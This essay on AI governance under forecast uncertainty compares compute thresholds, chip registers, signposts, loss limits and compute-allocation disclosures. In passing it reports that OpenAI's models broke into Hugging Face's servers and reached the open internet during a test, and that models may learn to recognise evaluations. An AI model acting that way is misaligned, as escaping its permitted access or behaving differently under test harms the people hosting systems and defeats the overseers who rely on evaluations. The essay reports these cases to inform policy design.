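But the staged release was much easier to correct than a law. OpenAI could publish the full model in any later month, but it could not take the model back once it was published. The regret from delaying was small, even though the danger didn't appear. Delaying only works if the developer can keep the model's weights secure. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

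### Building defences instead of controls

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, which means preparing to limit damage from whatever happens instead of relying on one forecast. Phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords, shows why. A marketer and a thief can ask an AI model for the same persuasive email, so restricting the model would either block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whoever wrote the message.

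Narayanan and Kapoor call several measures "no regret" policies because they would help under almost any future. These include early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. By contrast, restricting who can build powerful AI depends on training staying expensive. In their later essay, they warn that one breakthrough in cheaper training could undermine that approach. Efficiency gains and distillation have already substantially weakened the thresholds set in 2023.

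The attack on Hugging Face supports one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and weakens another. The company recovered by rebuilding its machines, as a resilient organisation should. But they had also argued that dangerous behaviour would show up early, because an AI system would have to behave well in minor tasks before anyone gave it access to important ones. OpenAI's models did show it early, during a test, but by breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

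Resilience also takes money and laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that American governments have been bad at providing either. Resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, while an export order needs only the executive branch. A government that rejects controls and then neglects resilience has done nothing to reduce the risk.

Their approach still relies on a forecast in one important respect. They cautiously support releasing more open models, which would spread defensive tools and increase competition. They concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. But no government can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. If that is right, it may be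 too late to change course by the time governments realize they need to.

### Easy to steer, hard to understand

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can change its direction easily but doesn't know which harms to prevent. By the time the harms are clear, businesses and people have come to rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct.

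Limits on computing power are a good example of this dilemma. Officials in 2026 know much more about the dangers, but they have far more places to inspect because efficiency gains keep letting smaller clusters achieve the same capabilities.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
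|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new training paradigms and greater use of inference; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can run and spread without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many small clusters; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
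| Reversible | Ways around chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence |

Most of the ratings have a simple explanation. Researchers can't unlearn a published method. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so a government could never prove that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model. But a state that refuses inspectors this year may admit them later. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

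These ratings are judgments, not measurements. Barnett's text is more pessimistic about chips than the table, and describes their widespread distribution as possibly "effectively irreversible". The reversible failures can also cause permanent ones. If a state evades chip monitoring and trains a catastrophically dangerous model, repairing the monitoring afterwards won't remove the model.

Barnett works at MIRI, which favours a halt. That is a reason to check the claim that keeping the option open would have relatively small downsides today, though it doesn't make the ratings wrong. Tracking chips and making companies report their models' abilities do seem to have small downsides. But Barnett also suggests limiting direct chip sales to small buyers and having them rent computing power instead. That would make them more dependent on a few large cloud companies, which is the kind of concentration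 Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

Barnett also argues that governments should act early because nobody can see a point of no return in advance. The premise is reasonable, but on its own it would justify any restriction at any time. The burdens of an early measure must also be proportionate to the danger it addresses.

### When an early measure is worth its price

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when more information is still to come, avoiding an irreversible step has a value of its own, because it leaves people free to use what they learn. An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to AI.

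Suppose a government will learn in a few years whether AI is catastrophically dangerous. It can start a register of advanced chips today at a cost of 4, or do nothing. If AI proves dangerous, the government will try to restrain it. Success will cost 200, mostly in lost benefits, and failure will cost 1,000. The register raises the chance of success from 30% to 70%, because inspectors will know where the chips are.

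If the danger is real, the expected loss is 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 1,000 = 760 without the register, and 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 440 with it, before adding the register's own loss of 4. The register therefore prevents an expected loss of 320 if the danger is real, but adds 4 whether or not it is. It is worth having if the chance of danger exceeds 4/320, or 1.25%. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is 15.2 without the register and 12.8 with it.

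More generally, an early measure pays if

cost < p × a × (q₁ − q₀) × (H − R),

where p is the chance of danger, a is the chance that the government would act on the news, q₁ and q₀ are the chances of success with and without the measure, H is the cost of failure, and R is the cost of successful restraint. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | The measure pays if the chance of danger is above |
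|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.25% |
| The government would act on the news only one time in ten | 12.5% |
| Lost control is easy to regain, so success is 68% likely even without a register | 25% |
| Nobody ever repeals the register, and its total cost grows to 80 | 25% |
| The measure is a limit on useful models that costs 100 | 31% |

A cheap measure against an unlikely danger can therefore be justified if the danger would be harder to reverse than the measure, but only if the measure keeps an option open and somebody would use that option. A register would do little about algorithmic progress, even though such progress is hard to reverse, because researchers would keep publishing. It would help with the spread of chips, which is hard to undo but cheap to track if officials start early. Shavit had proposed a directory of chips by March 2023, so governments could have known this at the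 time.

The government could also restrain AI immediately. If that costs 200 and is certain to work, the register is still the better choice unless the chance of danger is above about 45%. Someone who puts the chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 40% should therefore both choose the register. Under minimax regret, which doesn't take probabilities into account, immediate restraint is the better choice here.

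Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations like this because estimates of AI risk have no solid basis and often differ by orders of magnitude. A break-even figure partly addresses this objection, since people need only agree on whether the risk is above or below it. Their other objection, that nobody knows even the direction of some effects, is harder to answer. If the register gave a few companies tighter control and so made a disaster more likely, the saving could disappear.

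### Does restraint require limits on training?

The plan Barnett wants to keep possible would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all but small clusters into monitored data centres. It would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. It focuses on training because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, inspectors would have to watch even small clusters.

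That is a good argument if the danger comes from a model that anyone could copy and run. Other forms of restraint don't need a limit on training. The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026 without such a limit, and a law could require secure test environments without measuring training compute. Barnett accepts that monitoring training may be less relevant to governments that rely on liability or reporting. But these methods work only on developers within a government's reach, and no American official could have withdrawn Kimi K3 once people had downloaded its weights.

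Barnett's plan also has a weakness, because it relies on a compute threshold and algorithmic progress keeps lowering the compute a dangerous model would need. Barnett therefore thinks that a halt of more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research. A chip register is a light burden, but few people would say the same of the halt it makes possible, since inspectors might have to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. The register also becomes less useful every year that training gets more efficient.

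### Who should have been better prepared?

In 2026, two people who have worked at OpenAI disagreed about who was to blame for the lack of good rules. Joshua Achiam argued that safety advocates spent their effort on bills based on compute when they should have been developing standards that companies and officials could use. Adrien Ecoffet agreed that the advocates could have prepared better, but said they at least tried.

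Achiam is right that usable standards were missing. SB 1047 let developers write their own conditions for a shutdown. SB 53 lists the topics a safety framework must cover but lets each developer decide how strict to be. The federal government had hardly any published standards to apply when it began holding back models in 2026.

The criticism that advocates chose compute instead of standards is less fair. Anderljung and colleagues proposed safety standards in 2023, and most defenders of compute thresholds wanted to use them only to decide which models needed closer examination. SB 1047 also included some provisions for developing standards. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the amended bill would have set up a nine-member board and required the attorney general to consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol.

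Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Opponents argued that it should have regulated harmful uses of models rather than their development. That objection is weaker now, because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during development, and OpenAI then asked California to regulate that stage. Ecoffet's defence is therefore reasonable, though good intentions don't reduce a proposal's regret.

The history of American steamboat law suggests what better preparation might have achieved. In 1838, after a series of boiler explosions, Congress required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe". Inspectors applied different standards, and people kept dying. In 1852, 33 days after at least 70 people died on the steamboat Henry Clay, Congress passed a far more detailed law that specified boiler materials and pressure tests. Congress could hardly have devised those tests in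 a month, so engineers must already have known how to do them. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, California's best wording for reporting such an incident was in a vetoed bill and a discarded draft.

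## Which designs stay sound when the forecast is wrong?

A rule that adjusts to measurements usually works better than a rule with a fixed number when the forecast is wrong. If American officials had tied the 10^26 FLOP threshold to the compute needed to match GPT-4, it would have dropped to about 10^25 by March 2025, fifteen months before Anthropic began recommending that figure. But no single design handles every forecast error, and almost none handles distillation well.

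The people who drafted rules in 2023 could have been wrong in at least four ways. Efficiency could have improved faster or slower than they expected, followers could have copied abilities through distillation, or progress could have stalled. Efficiency did improve faster, and followers did copy abilities. But a design that handles only those two errors would repeat the original mistake, because the next forecast may be wrong in the opposite direction.

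### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

In adaptive planning, planners assume that the first version of a policy will turn out wrong. They choose a few measurements to watch, called signposts, and decide in advance what level of each will trigger a particular action. Britain's Environment Agency plans London's flood defences this way. Its plan for the Thames estuary describes several possible courses of action through the end of the century, and the agency tracks sea level and other indicators to decide when to switch between them.

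An ordinary review clause, like the one in SB 53, is weaker than a signpost because it only prompts officials to recommend a change. With a signpost, policymakers debate the response before anyone knows which companies it will hurt.

The trigger has to allow for the time a response takes. If a new rule takes L years to come into force, and the compute needed for an ability falls g-fold a year, officials have to act while the ability still needs g^L times the amount of compute that worries them. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year and the rule takes one year, they have to act at six times that amount.

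Here is what such a plan might have looked like in late 2023, with invented levels.

| Signpost | Level that triggers action | Action fixed in advance | When it would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least compute that matches GPT-4 | One fifth of GPT-4's own | Cut the compute threshold fivefold | December 2024, with DeepSeek's V3 |
| Ability of models below 10^25 FLOP | One overtakes a leading company's model less than a year old | Require ability tests below the threshold | January 2025, with R1 |
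| Behaviour during tests | A model reaches the open internet without permission | Stop the test and report it | May 2026, at OpenAI |
| Best score on a broad index | No rise for 18 months | Let the costliest duties lapse | Not yet |

Good levels are easy to choose with hindsight, so the dates don't show that officials would have chosen these. But the evidence for the first two was public well before California passed SB 53.

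### Thresholds that move

A legislature can write a declining compute threshold into the law, for instance by dividing it by three every year. Suppose the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a fixed threshold is too high by a factor of g^t. A threshold that falls by a factor of a each year is too high by a factor of (g/a)^t, or too low if a is larger than g. The table applies this to a threshold set in October 2023, with a = 3.

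| Actual yearly efficiency gain | Fixed threshold, December 2026 | Threshold divided by three each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 5 times too high | 6 times too low |
| 3-fold | 30 times too high | Correct |
| 6-fold | 260 times too high | 9 times too high |
| 16-fold | 5,400 times too high | 180 times too high |

The schedule ends up further off than the fixed figure only if the actual gain is below √3 (about 1.7-fold) a year, so a legislature in 2023 didn't need an accurate estimate to improve on a fixed number. The direction of the error still matters, because a threshold that is too low burdens harmless developers and one that is too high misses dangerous models.

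A formula can replace the schedule's guess with a measurement:

threshold now = original threshold × (least compute that matches a reference model ÷ reference model's compute)

The threshold in March 2025 would have been about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^26 × (2.3 × 10^24) ÷ (2.1 × 10^25), with GPT-4 as the reference model and Google's Gemma 3 27B as the matching model trained with the least compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that every threshold have a way to be updated, and this one would update without a vote. Someone would still have to judge whether two models match and get GPT-4's true compute from OpenAI. Distillation would also distort the result, since copying another model accounts for part of Gemma's lower compute.

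### Several triggers, or whole companies

The final version of SB 1047 required a model to meet both a compute test and a cost test to be covered. A rule could instead cover a model that meets any one of several tests, such as training compute above 10^25 FLOP, a high score for dangerous abilities, spending above a set amount, or involvement in a serious incident.

Suppose the compute test misses 50% of dangerous models, the ability test 40% and incident reports 30%. If the misses are independent, all three miss only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%, of dangerous models. Using all three also produces more false alarms. If each test independently flags 5% of harmless models, together they flag 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%.

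In practice, different tests miss some of the same models. R1's training run was cheap as well as small, so a spending test would probably have missed it along with the compute test. Ability tests and incident reports add more than a spending test does, because they don't depend on the size of the training run.

Ansari describes another way to combine measures, a weighted framework proposed by a researcher named Watson. But averaging can hide one high score. A model that scores 1 out of 10 for compute, 1 for spending and 10 for dangerous ability averages 4, which falls below a limit of 5. An "or" rule would cover that model because one score over the limit is enough.

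Duties can also apply to everything a developer builds, as they did for incident reports in the July 2025 draft of SB 53. They can be triggered when the developer trains one model above the threshold or spends a set amount on research. If Anthropic trained even one model above 10^26 FLOP in 2026, a company-based rule with that threshold would have covered all its models, while a model-based rule would have covered fewer than half. The company-based rule would also have covered models still in testing, which the attack on Hugging Face showed was necessary.

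These designs are weakest against a newcomer, especially one in another country that learns from the leaders' outputs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) partly answer this problem in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that if rules slow American companies, Chinese companies have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. That helps only if the rules slow the leaders, which a reporting duty does not do.

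### Rules that wait, rules that expire, and early preparation

An if-then rule needs no forecast of when a dangerous ability will appear. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, says in a call for research proposals that this makes the approach compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress, but warns that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

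Drafters can limit the damage by deciding what happens when a test is inconclusive. If a company must apply safeguards unless tests rule out an ability, a poor test leads to unnecessary safeguards instead of missing ones. Anthropic applied this reasoning to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

An expiry date guards against a rule that outlives its purpose, as Britain's red-flag law did. The rule lapses unless the legislature reviews and renews it. The chip register in the earlier example was much harder to justify if nobody ever repealed it, so an expiry date can make an early measure acceptable to people who think danger is unlikely. But a legislature may also fail to renew a rule that is still needed. If each renewal has a 70% chance of passing, a rule has only a 49% chance of being renewed twice.

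All these designs need people who can measure models and inspect companies, and a government can't train them during an emergency. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, applies this to "pacing", the term that became common in 2026 for deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. He argues that if nobody works out enforcement now, policymakers "will reach for a flawed version tomorrow". Early preparation commits the government to very little, so it is useful under almost any forecast but restrains nobody until officials use it.

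### A limit on prediction error

Pretraining loss, the measure of prediction error on which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wanted to base common limits, has an exact definition. If a model gave the N correct tokens in a text probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N).

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice between two equally likely options.

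OpenAI's proposal for "common limits" on training is in effect adaptive planning with loss as the signpost. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the main passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities once loss (the logarithm of perplexity) reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know which abilities. Developers would agree not to pass a first limit until they had met a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

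Loss has advantages besides its resistance to efficiency gains. According to Kaplan, researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss has also stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

Comparing companies is harder because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 600-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 180. One company splits the passage into 150 tokens and reports a loss of 1.2 per token, while the other splits it into 200 and reports 0.9. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a limit than they are. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.3 for both models. The companies would also have to use the same test text, which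 an outside organisation could supply.

Kaplan's main objection to a loss limit is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

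Kaplan raises two further problems. Companies could very easily make the figure look worse without weakening the model. They could also shift effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for that stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

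OpenAI's history supports the main objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the company's published curve as showing that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. A limit set in 2023 slightly beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, but it would have become severe once pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. These dates are approximate because OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement partly explains the curve's shape.

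The same history also shows the risk of ignoring pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, February 2025) argued that companies were turning from larger pretraining runs to reasoning, and that this shift undermined laws based on scale. That described OpenAI well at the time, but a law that dropped pretraining altogether in response would have gone out of date in 2026.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a loss limit might slow progress. He took 19 reasoning models with freely available weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

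ability score = constant + b × loss + c × release date.

The last term measures improvement that lower loss doesn't explain. It came to 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. On these figures, progress under a limit would continue at about 52% of its normal speed (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

Ivanov doubts that the result applies reliably to the leading companies, and the error could be in either direction. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into later stages, so progress might be faster than 52%. But some of the open models' gains probably came from distilling the leading companies' models, which were still improving, and those gains would shrink if the limit slowed the leading companies too.

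Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, but prefer other proposals. That seems right. A loss limit, unlike a compute threshold, accounts for more efficient pretraining, but it still depends on a forecast of which stage of training will matter. Kaplan would track loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together, these can detect progress from any source, though the last three are harder to measure precisely than loss.

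### Watching how companies divide their compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well staff can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic published its own current figures and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

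Giving outside evaluators access doesn't guarantee that the public learns much. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's October assessment by saying the information could speed up other developers. That reason would apply to almost any detailed report on AI research, so evaluators need an agreed list of figures they may always publish.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) focuses on how companies divide their compute. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and, for research, the code and data it used. Staff and AI tools would sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the plan's example, a limit reduces capabilities work from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while the share for customers rises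 from 19% to 51%.

The report would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had misclassified 10% of that compute, the chance that the sample would include at least one misclassified project is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If it had misclassified only 2%, the chance would be 45%. A reader would still have to recognise that the project was misclassified.

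Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies have strong reasons to mislead. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows. That would be a large breach, but 21% is still less than a third of the 66% in the example. Auditors could therefore use the method to show that a company had slowed its research substantially, but not that it had met the cap exactly.

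In a summary with the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid loop of AI improving itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short and would use it to set up a more durable system. The disclosures may be valuable even without the cap. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues with medium confidence that nearly every plan short of switching off the chips needs these disclosures, because limits on research can't work if nobody knows what the chips are doing.

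A fixed share for safety research also seems to stay sound under some uncertainty about how useful that research will be. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the main case, moving compute early from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Among the constant-share rules Gan tested, committing before anyone knows how well the safety methods work does little harm, unless the safety work also advances capabilities.

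Dean and Larsen partly deal with that exception by counting work with both effects as capabilities research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather count too much than too little.

Gan's results don't support the cap itself, though. Cutting capability research as well improved the outcome by at most one percentage point. Gan's model limits how long any ability may be delayed, but the main purpose of Larsen and Dean's cap is delay. People who disagree about the cap may therefore be disagreeing about how much delay society should accept.

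Under any limit, companies also build up potential progress that they can use once it ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover explain that a loss limit leaves companies with unused algorithms, and a cap on research compute leaves them with chips they can move back to research. Suppose a loss limit lasts a year while training methods improve sixfold. When it ends, switching to the new methods can improve a training run as much as using six times the compute. Relaxing the limit in small steps would make this jump smaller.

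A third kind of limit lets companies use models for AI research only once the models are some months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine this lag with a compute cap, because the cap slows research immediately and the lag's benefits last longer.

### A stress test

The table compares nine designs under four forecast errors, based on judgement rather than measurement. It assumes that the drafters expected efficiency to improve threefold a year and AI to keep advancing. "Too little" means a design misses dangerous work, and "too much" means it restricts or burdens harmless work.

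| Design | Efficiency faster than expected | Efficiency slower than expected | Ability copied by distillation | Capability stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold divided by three each year | Too little: it falls too slowly | Too much: it falls too quickly | Too little: the student's own run is tiny | Too much: it keeps falling for no reason |
| Threshold set by a measured formula | Adjusts, once testers find a match | Adjusts: it falls more slowly | Too little, or far too much if students' compute sets the figure | Adjusts, if efficiency stalls too |
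| Triggers joined by "or" | Adjusts: ability tests catch efficient models | Slightly too much: extra triggers add false alarms | Adjusts, if somebody tests the student | Too much: models still cross the compute line |
| Duties on whole companies | Adjusts for known leaders; too little for newcomers | Adjusts: few newcomers appear | Too little: the copier may be small or abroad | Too much: large companies keep paying |
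| If-then rules | Adjusts, if tests keep up | Adjusts: safeguards fall due later | Too little, if the copier isn't bound | Adjusts: no new safeguards fall due |
| Fixed threshold with an expiry date | Too little until the review | Adjusts at the review | Too little: a new number won't catch students | Adjusts: the rule can lapse |
| Early inspection capacity | Too little in time: small clusters become enough | Adjusts: inspectors have fewer sites to watch | Too little: copying needs few chips | Too much, but at low cost |
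| Loss limit | Adjusts for pretraining; too little for later stages | Adjusts: companies reach the limit later | Too little: the student gains ability after pretraining | Adjusts: nobody reaches the limit |
| Cap on research compute | Too little: each chip yields more progress | Too much: it slows research that is already slow | Too little for copiers outside the cap | Too much: it restricts research without need |

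Forecast errors caused by distillation are the hardest to handle. Only the joined triggers have much chance of catching a distilled model, because ability tests and incidents don't depend on how the model was trained. Even then, officials can do little about a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights. Defences such as faster software patching would have to protect against the models the rule misses.

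The stall column matters less than it seems to. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls a stall unlikely but predicts major changes even if models never improve again. In its first weeks of use in one security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. If progress stalled, a duty to test such models securely would still be worthwhile, but a cap on research would be much harder to justify.

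### Objections to flexible rules

Companies plan large training runs months ahead and want to know which rules will apply. Under a set schedule they know, and with an expiry date they at least know when the rule could change. A measured formula can produce a threshold they didn't expect, though officials could announce each new figure three months before it takes effect. With sixfold yearly gains, the threshold would then lag by a modest factor of 6^0.25, or about 1.6. Officials can't give the same notice for incident triggers and if-then rules, because nobody knows the date of an incident or a test result in advance.

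Joined triggers cover more harmless developers, as David Sacks fears a lower threshold would. In the example above, the share of harmless models covered rose from 5% to 14%. Most of those developers would face little burden if crossing the compute threshold required only a short report, and heavier duties applied only after a worrying test result or an incident. Company-based rules can use a revenue test to exempt small firms, but they may then miss a small firm with a dangerous model. A cap on research compute is burdensome as soon as it applies, so its scope has to be narrow.

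Officials may also neglect their power to revise a rule, or industry may persuade them to misuse it. Wheeler's history of broadcasting licences, whose conditions weakened over the years, illustrates the risk. If officials do nothing, a schedule or formula keeps operating, but a rule with an expiry date lapses. Legislatures can therefore let expensive restrictions expire unless renewed and keep cheap reporting requirements in force unless repealed. Signposts published in advance also make capture easier to see, because officials who ignore one have to explain why. Despite these safeguards, a legislature can still rewrite the whole law.

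If-then rules are the most vulnerable to bad tests. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being evaluated, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. Outside evaluators can catch careless or dishonest testing by a company, but they can't fix a test that no longer works. Company-wide duties and incident triggers don't depend on such tests, though the triggers take effect only after something has gone wrong. A measured threshold also needs ability scores, but it can use many models from many developers, so one misleading result does less harm. Loss limits don't require tests of dangerous abilities, but Kaplan and Larsen's group both warn that companies can manipulate the loss figure too.
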